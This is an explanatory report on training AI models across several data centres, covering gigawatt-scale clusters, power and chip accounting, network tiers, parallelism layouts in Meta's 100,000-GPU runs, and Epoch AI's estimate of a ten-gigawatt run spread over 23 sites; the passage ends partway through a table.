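# Training and running AI across several data centres: engineering, power and governance of very large compute clusters

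## What is a gigawatt AI cluster, and why link several of them?

A gigawatt AI cluster is a group of computers for training and running AI models, usually on one campus, with a power capacity of about a billion watts. That is enough to power a mid-sized city such as San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Clusters of this size are new. In September 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's records had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of the time. By the end of November 2026, the largest had nearly fifteen times as much. This fits Epoch AI's finding that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

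Some AI developers also train a single model on chips in several data centres at once. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra this way, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples and notes that the distances between the data centres are not public.

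### Chips, racks and units

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. Builders mount accelerators in servers, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets a little taller than a person. One common Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Strictly, one GB200 is a package containing two B200 GPUs, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources that give a number of "GB200" chips usually mean single GPUs, in which case reading the term literally doubles the GPU count.

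A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how large a training run was. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip or cluster works. A chip performs more operations per second on less precise numbers, such as 8-bit rather than 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts at 8 bits because it believes most of the largest training runs now use that format. On this basis, one H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. (Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that, but that applies only when the chip can skip over zeros.) Because chips differ so much, it's convenient to state a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match its peak speed.

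Power figures need similar care because they can refer to either IT power or total site power. IT power is the capacity that feeds the computing hardware, while total site power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of total to IT power at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Google and Amazon that run enormous clouds, and 1.4 for everyone else. A "one-gigawatt" site therefore has a gigawatt for its computers if the figure refers to IT power, but only 710 to 830 megawatts (MW) if it refers to total site power. Both figures measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because machines stand idle or undergo maintenance.

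### What the machines do

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Each copy then produces a gradient, a list of corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all the copies combine their gradients before any of them continues. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that such a step takes about 20 seconds on average in a Meta job on nearly 100,000 GPUs. Because every copy must wait for the slowest one, a single chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow, as Patel and colleagues point out. Pre-training therefore needs many well-matched chips, all available at the same time, with fast links among them.

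Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and separate copies of the model can do that without exchanging anything until the scores come in. Kryś and colleagues think post-training, the broader stage that includes reinforcement learning, is especially well suited to sites with slow connections between them.

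Inference means running a finished model for users. Each request occupies only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and the copies don't have to coordinate with each other. The main requirements are quick answers and enough capacity for the busiest hour. Of the three, pre-training is the hardest to spread across distant sites.

### Three kinds of network

Engineers classify a cluster's networks by how far they reach. A scale-up network joins the accelerators within a rack or pod so tightly that they can behave almost like one large chip. A scale-out network joins the racks within a data centre, and a scale-across network joins buildings or regions. The term "scale-across" is recent, and *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on designing infrastructure for training over several data centres, is named after it.

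Signals in optical fibre travel at about 208,000 km/s, the speed Patel and colleagues use, so each kilometre adds roughly 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) in each direction. The delays below are for typical distances and include only this travel time, not delays from equipment.

| Network | What it joins | Typical distance | One-way delay from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Accelerators in a rack or pod | Up to about 10 m | 0.05 microseconds |
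| Scale-out | Racks in one data centre | Up to about 500 m | 2.4 microseconds |
| Scale-across, nearby | Buildings of one campus | Up to about 10 km | 48 microseconds |
| Scale-across, regional | Campuses in different regions | 100 to 4,500 km | 0.5 to 22 milliseconds |

The upper end of the last row is the width of the United States, for which Patel and colleagues give a round trip of 43.2 milliseconds. Over short distances, the switches along the way add more delay than the fibre. According to Salpekar and colleagues, the delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings.

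Links between distant machines also have less capacity. Oversubscription compares the traffic machines could send with what the link above them can carry. In Meta's cluster, the ratio is 1:2.8 both between zones and between buildings, so these links can carry a little over a third of full demand. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) cites a tighter ratio of about 1:4.5 for Meta's large aggregation layers.

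### From one gigawatt to one training run

These terms can be used to estimate how much computing a gigawatt can power. The table assumes a hyperscaler's site with one gigawatt of total power, filled with Nvidia's GB300 racks and used entirely for one job for 100 days.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total site power | Starting point | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | Peak PUE of 1.2 | 833 MW |
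| Power for accelerator servers | Other IT equipment adds 14% | 731 MW |
| Accelerators | 2 kW of server power per GPU | 365,000 |
| Racks | 72 GPUs per rack | 5,100 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.53 per GPU | 920,000 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per H100e | 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s |
| 100 days at peak speed | 8.64 million seconds | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| 100 days of real training | 35% utilisation, 80% goodput | 4.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

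The PUE and the 14% are Epoch AI's defaults. The 2 kW comes from a SpaceX securities filing, cited on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, that lists 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean power for the servers. Epoch AI counts these chips as 278,000 H100e, or 2.53 each. These assumptions roughly match its estimates elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 58,300 chips of this generation and 129 MW of IT power at Meta's Aiken site, or 2.2 kW per chip, compared with 2.3 kW here after adding the 14%.

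The last row is the least certain. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model while training is running. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as more chips became slightly slow; 35% is the midpoint. Goodput is the share of allocated time that a cluster spends on useful training steps, and it falls as clusters grow because failures become more frequent. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If every chip has to stop and restart together, which takes up to 10 minutes, as few as 8 of every 18 minutes are productive, or 44%. Their method restarts only the affected part of the cluster and cuts the stall to 3 minutes, for a goodput of 80%.

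Pessimistic values of 30% and 44% give about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and optimistic values of 40% and 80% give about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Even that range may be too narrow, since the ByteDance run is from 2024 or earlier and neither number comes from a cluster of 365,000 chips. The conversion will also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* page projects 5.1 million H100e for a Stargate site in New Mexico due in late 2028, and Epoch AI elsewhere estimates the site's IT power at 1,750 MW. That would be well over twice as much computing per watt as in the table.

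### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km apart. These were the five largest operating data centres by IT power at the end of November 2026.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
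| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Such a site can be built quickly. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, and Epoch AI puts the site at 239 MW that October, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. It has since grown past New Carlisle, which still led Epoch AI's ranking on 6 November. Fairwater Atlanta grew by two buildings in October 2025 and two more in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* page projects no further growth. The page lists the site under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN"; a WAN, or wide-area network, connects distant places. New Carlisle is second in power but third in computing capacity, probably because Amazon's Trainium chips deliver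 less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the newest Nvidia GPUs.

All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, a margin wide enough to reorder most of the table. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page has confirmation from Oracle for six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, and infers the other two from the pace of construction. The database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, and Epoch AI thinks it captures about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%.

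Sites under construction are larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists planned 2028 capacities of 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, 1,925 MW for New Carlisle and 1,632 MW for Meta's Hyperion. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction across several sites and hopes to have about 13 GW in 2027. They think this is possible and say they have identified more than 9 GW of the 13 GW.

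The largest projects in the news are not yet running any chips. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. It expects the first 800 MW of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). SpaceX wants up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, for a campus that Elon Musk named Colossus 3 on 27 November. The county's planning commission is due to vote on the project on 9 December, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Such plans can change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI once intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since taken up the adjacent 900 MW site.

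### Why developers link sites

Power is the most common reason given for linking data centres. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 GW or more by 2030, and argue that several smaller data centres are easier to supply than one site of that size. In 2024, Patel and colleagues also pointed to permits and construction time, and thought that training at a single site was already close to its limit. That judgement was early, as the largest site has since grown almost fifteenfold. But demand has grown too. Epoch AI earlier projected that, if past trends held, the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100e within two years, which is more than any site now operating has.

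Cooling can also limit how much computing one place can support. In 2024 Microsoft's largest training cluster was in the Arizona desert and consumed 2.24 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the company's average. After bad press, Microsoft had to plan its next buildings there around air-cooled chillers, which save water but use more electricity.

Land matters because a developer that has filled one campus can often find room for another nearby. Google had three campuses about 15 miles (24 km) apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Epoch AI estimates that each held between 80,000 and 160,000 H100e in May and June 2026. Each is much smaller than the sites in the table above, but together they have about half a million H100e, two-thirds as many as Fairwater Atlanta.

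Linking also keeps older clusters useful for the largest jobs. Colossus 1 in Memphis has 340 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 276,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page. Using it with Colossus 2 in one run would add almost a fifth to the newer site's capacity. Anthropic currently rents all of Colossus 1.

### Distributed and decentralised training

From here on, "distributed training" means that one organisation trains a model across several sites, and "decentralised training" means that many independent owners train a model together, usually over the internet. Published sources often swap the two terms. Engineers have long used "distributed" for any training run on more than one GPU, which now includes every large model's. Patel and colleagues use it both for groups of GPUs in general and for linked campuses.

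Kryś and colleagues proposed much the same distinction, but their test for decentralised training is the absence of a central coordinator, which is harder to establish than who owns the chips. Few projects, if any, would pass that test. The researchers acknowledge that no training method was fully decentralised in mid-2025, yet they still class INTELLECT-1, a model that many contributors trained over the internet, as decentralised.

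## How is one training run divided among chips and buildings?

Developers divide a large training run in several ways at once, because each way puts a different load on the network. Chips that share one matrix multiplication may have to exchange results hundreds of times a second. Complete copies of the model only have to combine their gradients once per training step, which can last 20 seconds. Developers usually keep the frequent exchanges on fast links inside a server or rack and let the rarer ones cross between buildings.

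### One training step

A language model is a stack of similar layers. It takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer changes these numbers, known as activations, but passes on a table of the same size. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of AI training, describes a training step roughly as follows:

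1. In the forward pass, text goes through all the layers, and the model predicts the next token at every position.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first, computing how each parameter contributed to the errors. The result is the gradient.
3. A step typically covers 1 to 10 million tokens, far more than fit in memory at once, so the chips repeat the two passes on one piece of the batch after another and add up the gradients.
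4. Chips that worked on different data combine their gradients, and an optimisation algorithm uses the total to update the parameters.

The tutorial's running example is a model the size of GPT-2, with 128 million parameters and 12 layers. Each piece of the batch has 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At 2 bytes per number, the activations for each piece take up 50 megabytes (MB) and the gradient takes up 256 MB. The size of the activations depends on how much text the chips process at a time, and the size of the gradient depends on how many parameters the model has. Most of the choices below depend on which of the two has to be sent.

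A model this small fits on one chip. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes (GB) for the parameters alone. The chips also store gradients, activations and running statistics for the optimisation algorithm, so training usually takes 4 to 10 times that much memory, which is more than any single accelerator has.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism uses several copies of the model, each working on its own share of the batch. The copies combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that gives every participant the sum or average of what all of them sent. The common ring method cuts the gradient into one chunk per chip and passes the chunks around a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. For *p* chips and a gradient of size *M*, each chip sends 2*M*(*p* − 1)/*p*, which is always less than 2*M*. With eight chips and a 256 MB gradient,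 each chip sends 448 MB, compared with 1.8 GB if it sent its whole gradient to the other seven. The method takes 2(*p* − 1) rounds, one after another, which is 14 rounds for eight chips and 2,046 for 1,024 chips, so delays add up in large rings. Arranging the chips in a tree would take only about 20 rounds for 1,024 chips, but traffic concentrates near the root, so engineers usually prefer rings for large transfers.

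Even one exchange per step can slow training noticeably. In the tutorial's test on seven GPUs joined by slow 10-gigabit links, the all-reduce took up 24.5% of each step, and the seven GPUs together were only 4.69 times as fast as one.

Plain data parallelism also requires each chip to hold the whole model. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) avoids this by storing only a share of the parameters, gradients and optimisation statistics on each chip. Just before computing a layer, the chips collect its parameters from each other. After the layer's backward pass, they add up its gradients, and each chip keeps only the total for its own share. This involves about 1.5 times as much traffic as plain data parallelism, but much of it can overlap with computation. The chips can fetch the next layer's parameters while they compute the current one, and can combine a layer's gradients while the backward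 pass continues through earlier layers.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, called a stage. A stage sends its activations to the next one, and during the backward pass it receives gradients of the same size in return. Only neighbouring stages need a connection. Because a stage is idle until it receives data from its neighbour, engineers cut the batch into small microbatches so that all the stages can work on different ones at once. Some idle time, known as the bubble, remains at the start and end of each step. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle to working time as (PP − 1)/(*V* × *M*), where PP is the number of chip groups in the pipeline, *M* is the number of microbatches, and *V* is the number of separate chunks of the model that each group holds. With 8 groups, 8 microbatches and one chunk per group, the ratio is 88%.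 Using 32 microbatches lowers it to 22%, and also giving each group two chunks lowers it to 11%. Both changes increase the number of transfers between stages, which matters a great deal if the stages are in different buildings.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer among chips. Each chip multiplies its part, and the chips must then combine their partial results, in an operation called an all-reduce, before any can continue. Each layer normally needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the tutorial's example, an all-reduce occurs every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass.

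Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The experts are sub-networks that replace part of a layer, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Every chip therefore sends tokens to many others and then gets the results back. Together, the chips must hold all the experts in memory, but each token uses only a few, so developers can add parameters without adding much arithmetic.

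Large runs combine most of these methods. Many also use context parallelism, which divides long sequences of text among chips.

### Which traffic can leave the building?

A slow link does little harm if the chips have other work to do while they wait. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's communication software and ranks the forms of parallelism on this basis. The last column of the table below gives that ranking. The sizes are for the tutorial's small model on eight GPUs, with one expert per token for expert parallelism.

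| Form | What chips send | How often | Size in the example | Can computation hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results | 4 times per layer for each piece of the batch | 50 MB | Often not at all |
| Expert | Tokens and results | 4 times per mixture-of-experts layer for each piece | 44 MB | Partly |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | Twice per stage boundary for each piece | 50 MB | Partly |
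| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 256 MB | Mostly |

Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over a long link. If half of a group's chips were 100 km away, a signal would need about 1 millisecond to go there and back, which is two-thirds of the time between all-reduces in the example, not counting the time to send 50 MB. Capacity is also a problem, since Si and colleagues put even the network between servers at about an eighth of the speed of the links inside a server with eight H100s. Expert parallelism works slightly better over long links, but every chip in the group still exchanges data with every other, several times per layer.

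Pipeline and data parallelism remain candidates for the outermost level, which crosses the longest links, and systems published by 2024 differed on which to put there. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts tensor parallelism innermost, followed by context and pipeline parallelism, with data parallelism outermost because FSDP can do its transfers in the background. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) system also kept tensor parallelism within one server, but it placed data-parallel groups close together to limit their traffic between larger groups of servers.

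### Meta's runs on 100,000 GPUs

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. For Llama 4 it used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement. Each building has several zones. Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay within a zone, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Network oversubscription between buildings ranges from about 1:3 to 1:8.

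With this layout, 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings. The 99th-percentile delay is 40 microseconds within a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. Congestion is rare, even though Meta has switched off the network's standard congestion control and relies on large buffers and on its own software to pace transfers. Switches flag congestion on 0.05% of packets within buildings and less than 0.01% between them. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation at this scale but give no figure.

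This is good evidence that synchronous training works across neighbouring buildings, but not across regions. Light in fibre covers less than 18 km in 85 microseconds, and equipment causes part of that delay.

Li and colleagues say that Meta's cross-building jobs use FSDP, while Si and colleagues say that Meta moved the outermost level from FSDP to hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP). The two papers may describe different runs. In HSDP, each group of about 4,000 GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, sharded within the group, and the groups exchange only gradients, not parameters, at the end of each step. Meta switched mainly for reliability, because in FSDP every chip holds a share of the model that the others need, so one failure stops them all. HSDP allowed the partial restarts that Salpekar and colleagues tested.

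### Data or pipeline parallelism between buildings?

Several earlier studies of training across distant sites recommended pipeline parallelism for the outermost level. One of them, *CrossPipe* (2025), found that it was often the better choice, especially on poor connections. Its schedules cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with standard pipeline schedules. Meta's production jobs use the opposite arrangement, so Li and colleagues compared the two. They considered only changes that leave training mathematically the same, which rules out methods such as DiLoCo, where sites rarely exchange updates.

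Their formulas for the approximate volume of traffic show what the choice depends on:

| Outermost level | Data exchanged |
|---|---|
| Pipeline, per microbatch and model chunk | 2 × (*H*/TP) × (*S*/CP) × *m* |
| Data, per layer and step, ordinary model | (4*H*² + 3*HF*)/TP |
| Data, per layer and step, mixture of experts | (4*H*² + 3*HF*ₑ × *E*/EP)/TP |

*H* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, *S* the length of a sequence and *m* the number of sequences in a microbatch. *F* is the inner width of a layer's feed-forward part, *F*ₑ is that width within one expert, and *E* is the number of experts. TP, CP and EP are the numbers of chips that share the work by tensor, context and expert parallelism, respectively.

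Pipeline traffic grows with the number of microbatches and chunks, but not with the number of experts. Going from 2 to 44 microbatches multiplies it by 22. Data-parallel traffic does not depend on batch size, but it grows with the number of parameters and therefore with the number of experts. Going from 16 to 128 experts, with 16 chips sharing them, multiplies the expert part of data-parallel traffic by eight.

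The first experiment used a dense model, meaning an ordinary one without experts, with 17 billion parameters. It ran on 64 H100s in a single research cluster, where software limited the bandwidth between GPUs that were supposed to be in different buildings. Up to an oversubscription of 1:4, the two layouts were about equally fast. At 1:16, the layout with data parallelism outermost was 28.47% faster. (The paper's percentages appear to be cuts in the time per step, since it elsewhere gives the same result as both 54.39% and 2.19 times the speed.)

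The second experiment used a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters on 128 H100s in two real clusters. The team disabled up to 44 of the 48 links between the clusters to create a bottleneck. Here pipeline parallelism worked better once oversubscription exceeded 1:4. With 128 experts and a ratio of 1:16, it took 49.4% less time.

The number of experts explains much of this reversal. A token passes through only one or a few experts, so adding experts doesn't enlarge the activations that a pipeline sends. But every expert adds parameters and gradients that data parallelism has to move. Mixture-of-experts layers also take longer to compute, which leaves more time for pipeline transfers to run in the background.

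The comparison isn't clean, however, because the two experiments also differed in hardware and batch size. From the published settings, each pipeline handled 11 microbatches per step in the dense test and only 4 in the mixture-of-experts test, which by itself favours pipeline parallelism in the second. Tests that changed one thing at a time are more informative. When the team raised the number of experts from 16 to 128, step time grew faster with data parallelism outermost. When they cut the dense model's batch from 176 sequences to 88, the gap between the layouts closed, and with smaller batches pipeline parallelism won. A dense model with a small batch can therefore also do better with a pipeline between buildings, so the choice of layout shouldn't depend only on whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts.

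Li and colleagues could only simulate larger scales. In their simulation of Meta's dense-model job on 100,000 GPUs, placing pipeline parallelism outermost performed the same or worse, by up to 6.60% at four times the default oversubscription. The job has many pipeline stages, which need many microbatches to stay busy, and only one layer per chunk, so a single step would involve hundreds of transfers between buildings. Spreading the job over more buildings also hurt the pipeline layout more.

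A simulation of mixture-of-experts training covered two buildings with about 4,000 GPUs each. Reducing the bandwidth between the buildings slowed data parallelism substantially but had little effect on pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism also performed poorly when 1,024 chips shared each ring and the delay per link rose to 1,000 microseconds, which corresponds to about 200 km of fibre. A ring of that size splits the data into such small chunks that nearly all the time is spent waiting for signals to arrive.

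### Schedules and hierarchical aggregation

Developers can also reduce the number of crossings without changing the outermost level, for example by changing the pipeline schedule, the order in which the stages do their work. Meta's production schedule, DoraPP, assigns chunks of the model to stages in rotation. With four chunks and two stages, each stage in its own building, chunks 1 and 3 go to the first building and chunks 2 and 4 to the second, so a microbatch crosses three times in the forward pass. A V-shaped schedule assigns chunks 1 and 4 to the first building and chunks 2 and 3 to the second, which reduces the crossings to two.

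Meta's V-shaped schedule, interleaved ZBV, spends more time on computation. In tests with the 17-billion-parameter model, DoraPP was faster at low oversubscription and interleaved ZBV was faster beyond about 1:8. Both schedules split the backward pass into two parts. Each stage can then send the gradients that the previous stage is waiting for early, and compute the gradients for its own parameters later, in what would otherwise be idle time.

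The equivalent technique for data parallelism is hierarchical aggregation. Li and colleagues tested it with four copies of the dense model, two in each emulated building. Each pair added up its gradients locally, then one leader per pair exchanged totals with the other pair's leader. This takes fewer operations between buildings than FSDP but more memory, so the team had to halve the microbatch from four sequences to two. The smaller microbatch made the method slightly slower than FSDP at moderate oversubscription, but at 1:16 the method was 6.83% faster. They expect the extra memory use to matter less in very large runs, where limits on the total batch size may force microbatches of a single sequence anyway.

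### Distance and lost packets

To test distance separately from bandwidth, Li and colleagues put spools of fibre up to 500 km long between two clusters and timed transfers. Completion times rose in proportion to distance, except for 2 GB all-reduces among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. Distance slowed large messages less, because throughput cannot exceed a message's size divided by its delay. At 500 km the fibre delay is about 2.4 milliseconds, so a message must be roughly 120 MB to make full use of a 400-gigabit link. An 8 MB message would reach at most about 7% of the link's speed. The tests measured transfers between GPUs, not training runs, so they are weak evidence about synchronous training at 500 km and weaker still at 1,000 km or more.

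How much a given delay slows training depends heavily on the job. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real training runs to model how long the same operations would take on slower networks. Llama 70B on 128 GPUs hardly slowed down until the delay between servers reached about 100 microseconds. Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model, was sensitive from about 50 microseconds when it ran on 4,096 GPUs. Raising the delay from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increased its modelled runtime from about 11 seconds to 31. The critical path, the chain of operations that determines the total time, contained about 22,500 messages between servers, so an extra millisecond on each would add 22.5 seconds. On 16 GPUs the same delay added less than 0.3%. These results show why developers choose carefully which messages travel far, but they aren't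 forecasts for a run split between buildings, because the modelled delay applies to every link between servers, including those a developer would keep short.

Long links also lose more packets. In Meta's network, the loss rate between regions is more than 20 times the rate within buildings. Under the usual recovery method, the sender goes back to the missing packet and sends everything again from there, which costs at least one round trip. In simulations of the dense-model job, raising the delay per link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds had these effects:

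| Packet loss | Data parallelism outermost | Pipeline parallelism outermost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 times the step time | 1.10 times |
| 0.02% | 1.30 times | 1.93 times |

One lost packet in 5,000 turns a modest slowdown into a near doubling for the pipeline layout. Pipelines slow down more because they make many separate transfers that the next stage has to wait for. With data parallelism, usually only the first layer's transfers hold up the step. For links beyond about 20 km, Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data in advance so that the receiver can repair a loss without waiting.

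The best way to spread traffic over parallel paths may depend on distance. Packet spraying, which sends successive packets by different routes, worked best between nearby buildings. But one common Nvidia network card can track only 512 packets in flight per connection, or about 2 MB, which limits a connection to 16 gigabits per second at a delay of 1,000 microseconds. In simulation, spraying was then up to 11.44% slower than sending each connection's packets along a fixed route, unless the chips opened more connections.

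### Letting software choose the layout

Because so many of these choices interact, Li and colleagues built a planning tool, also called ScaleAcross Explorer, that searches for the fastest combination. It estimates the step time for different layouts, microbatch sizes, model chunks and pipeline schedules, then recommends network settings. They compared it with configurations that Meta's engineers had tuned by hand and with Sailor, an existing tool that always puts pipeline parallelism outermost.

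| Test | Type | Time saved compared with Meta's configuration | Time saved compared with Sailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40B mixture of experts, 128 GPUs, 10 km apart | Testbed | 8.93–54.39% | 23.07–37.59% |
| 17B dense model, 64 GPUs | Testbed | 0.12–64.62% | 16.38–26.21% |
| Dense model, 100,000 GPUs | Simulation | 1.04–8.10% | About 57–62% (Sailor took 2.32–2.63 times as long) |

In the dense-model test, the tool moved pipeline parallelism to the outermost level when bandwidth was short, because the production batch size was small. The largest savings came in such cases, where the hand-tuned layout suited the network badly, so they don't show what Meta could gain on its biggest jobs. At 100,000 GPUs, data parallelism was already outermost and the tool left it there. It saved time mainly by using fewer pipeline stages inside the buildings. Fewer stages meant larger data-parallel groups, which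 are more sensitive to delay, so the saving shrank to 1.04% at a delay of 1,000 microseconds.

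## Can distant sites train one model in step?

Distant sites can probably train one model in step, even over thousands of kilometres, if the batches are very large and the links very fast. In synchronous training, the sites combine their gradients at every step, and all of them wait for the result. Meta does this between neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has done it over about 1,000 km with 3,072 GPUs. For longer distances or larger clusters, the evidence comes from calculations, and no developer appears to have published the details of a frontier-scale run between regions.

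### How long does one exchange take?

The time an exchange takes is the sum of propagation delay and transmission time. Propagation delay is the time a signal needs to travel, about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre. Transmission time is the time needed to send all the data, which depends on the amount of data and the bandwidth of the link. More bandwidth shortens transmission time but does not change propagation delay.

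Suppose the sites form a ring and pass gradients around it in both directions at once. One exchange then takes approximately

*T* = *D* × 5 µs + *K* × 28 µs + *P* × *b*/*W*

where *D* is the length of the ring in kilometres, *K* the number of sites, *P* the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits per gradient value and *W* the bandwidth of each link in each direction. The 28 microseconds are a typical delay for the optical equipment at a site. (Strictly, the last term should be multiplied by (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 0.96 for 23 sites.)

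Exchanging gradients between sites slows training less when the sites compute for longer between exchanges. Doubling the batch size doubles the computing time per step but leaves the exchange unchanged. A faster cluster finishes each batch sooner and has to exchange gradients more often, so it loses a larger share of its time to the exchanges.

### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) considers a hypothetical training run spread across sites in the eastern United States. (Epoch AI calls the run "decentralized", but it has a single owner, so it counts as distributed training in the sense used above.) Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fibre connects the sites. The model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion. Training it on 2,000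 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 100 times as much as training Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10 GW at 196 kW per 72-GPU rack | 51,000 racks, 3.7 million GPUs |
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per step | 100 days divided by 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
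| Propagation delay | 4,800 km × 5 µs | 24 ms |
| Equipment delay | 23 sites × 28 µs | 0.6 ms |
| Transmission time | 72 trillion × 16 bits at 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Whole exchange | Sum of the three delays | About 220 ms |

The exchange takes less than 5% as long as the computing, so it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The actual delay should be shorter, because part of the exchange can overlap with computation. The servers could also handle the traffic. The smallest site would need two links, each carrying 6 petabits (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) per second, and its racks, about 1,530 in total, would have a combined network capacity of 44 petabits per second.

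Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2%. This estimate leaves out the transceivers, which convert between electrical and optical signals. If each carries 800 gigabits per second, a 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 at each end, and the whole ring needs 345,000. Even at $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

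### What happens with smaller batches or slower links?

The example depends heavily on its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. This is an estimate of the critical batch size, beyond which adding more data to a step does little to improve the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated it from Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size. By comparison, the largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was 63 million tokens.

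The table below varies one or two of the example's assumptions at a time. It still assumes the worst case, in which the sites do no computing during an exchange.

| Change | Computing per step | Exchange | Added to a 100-day run |
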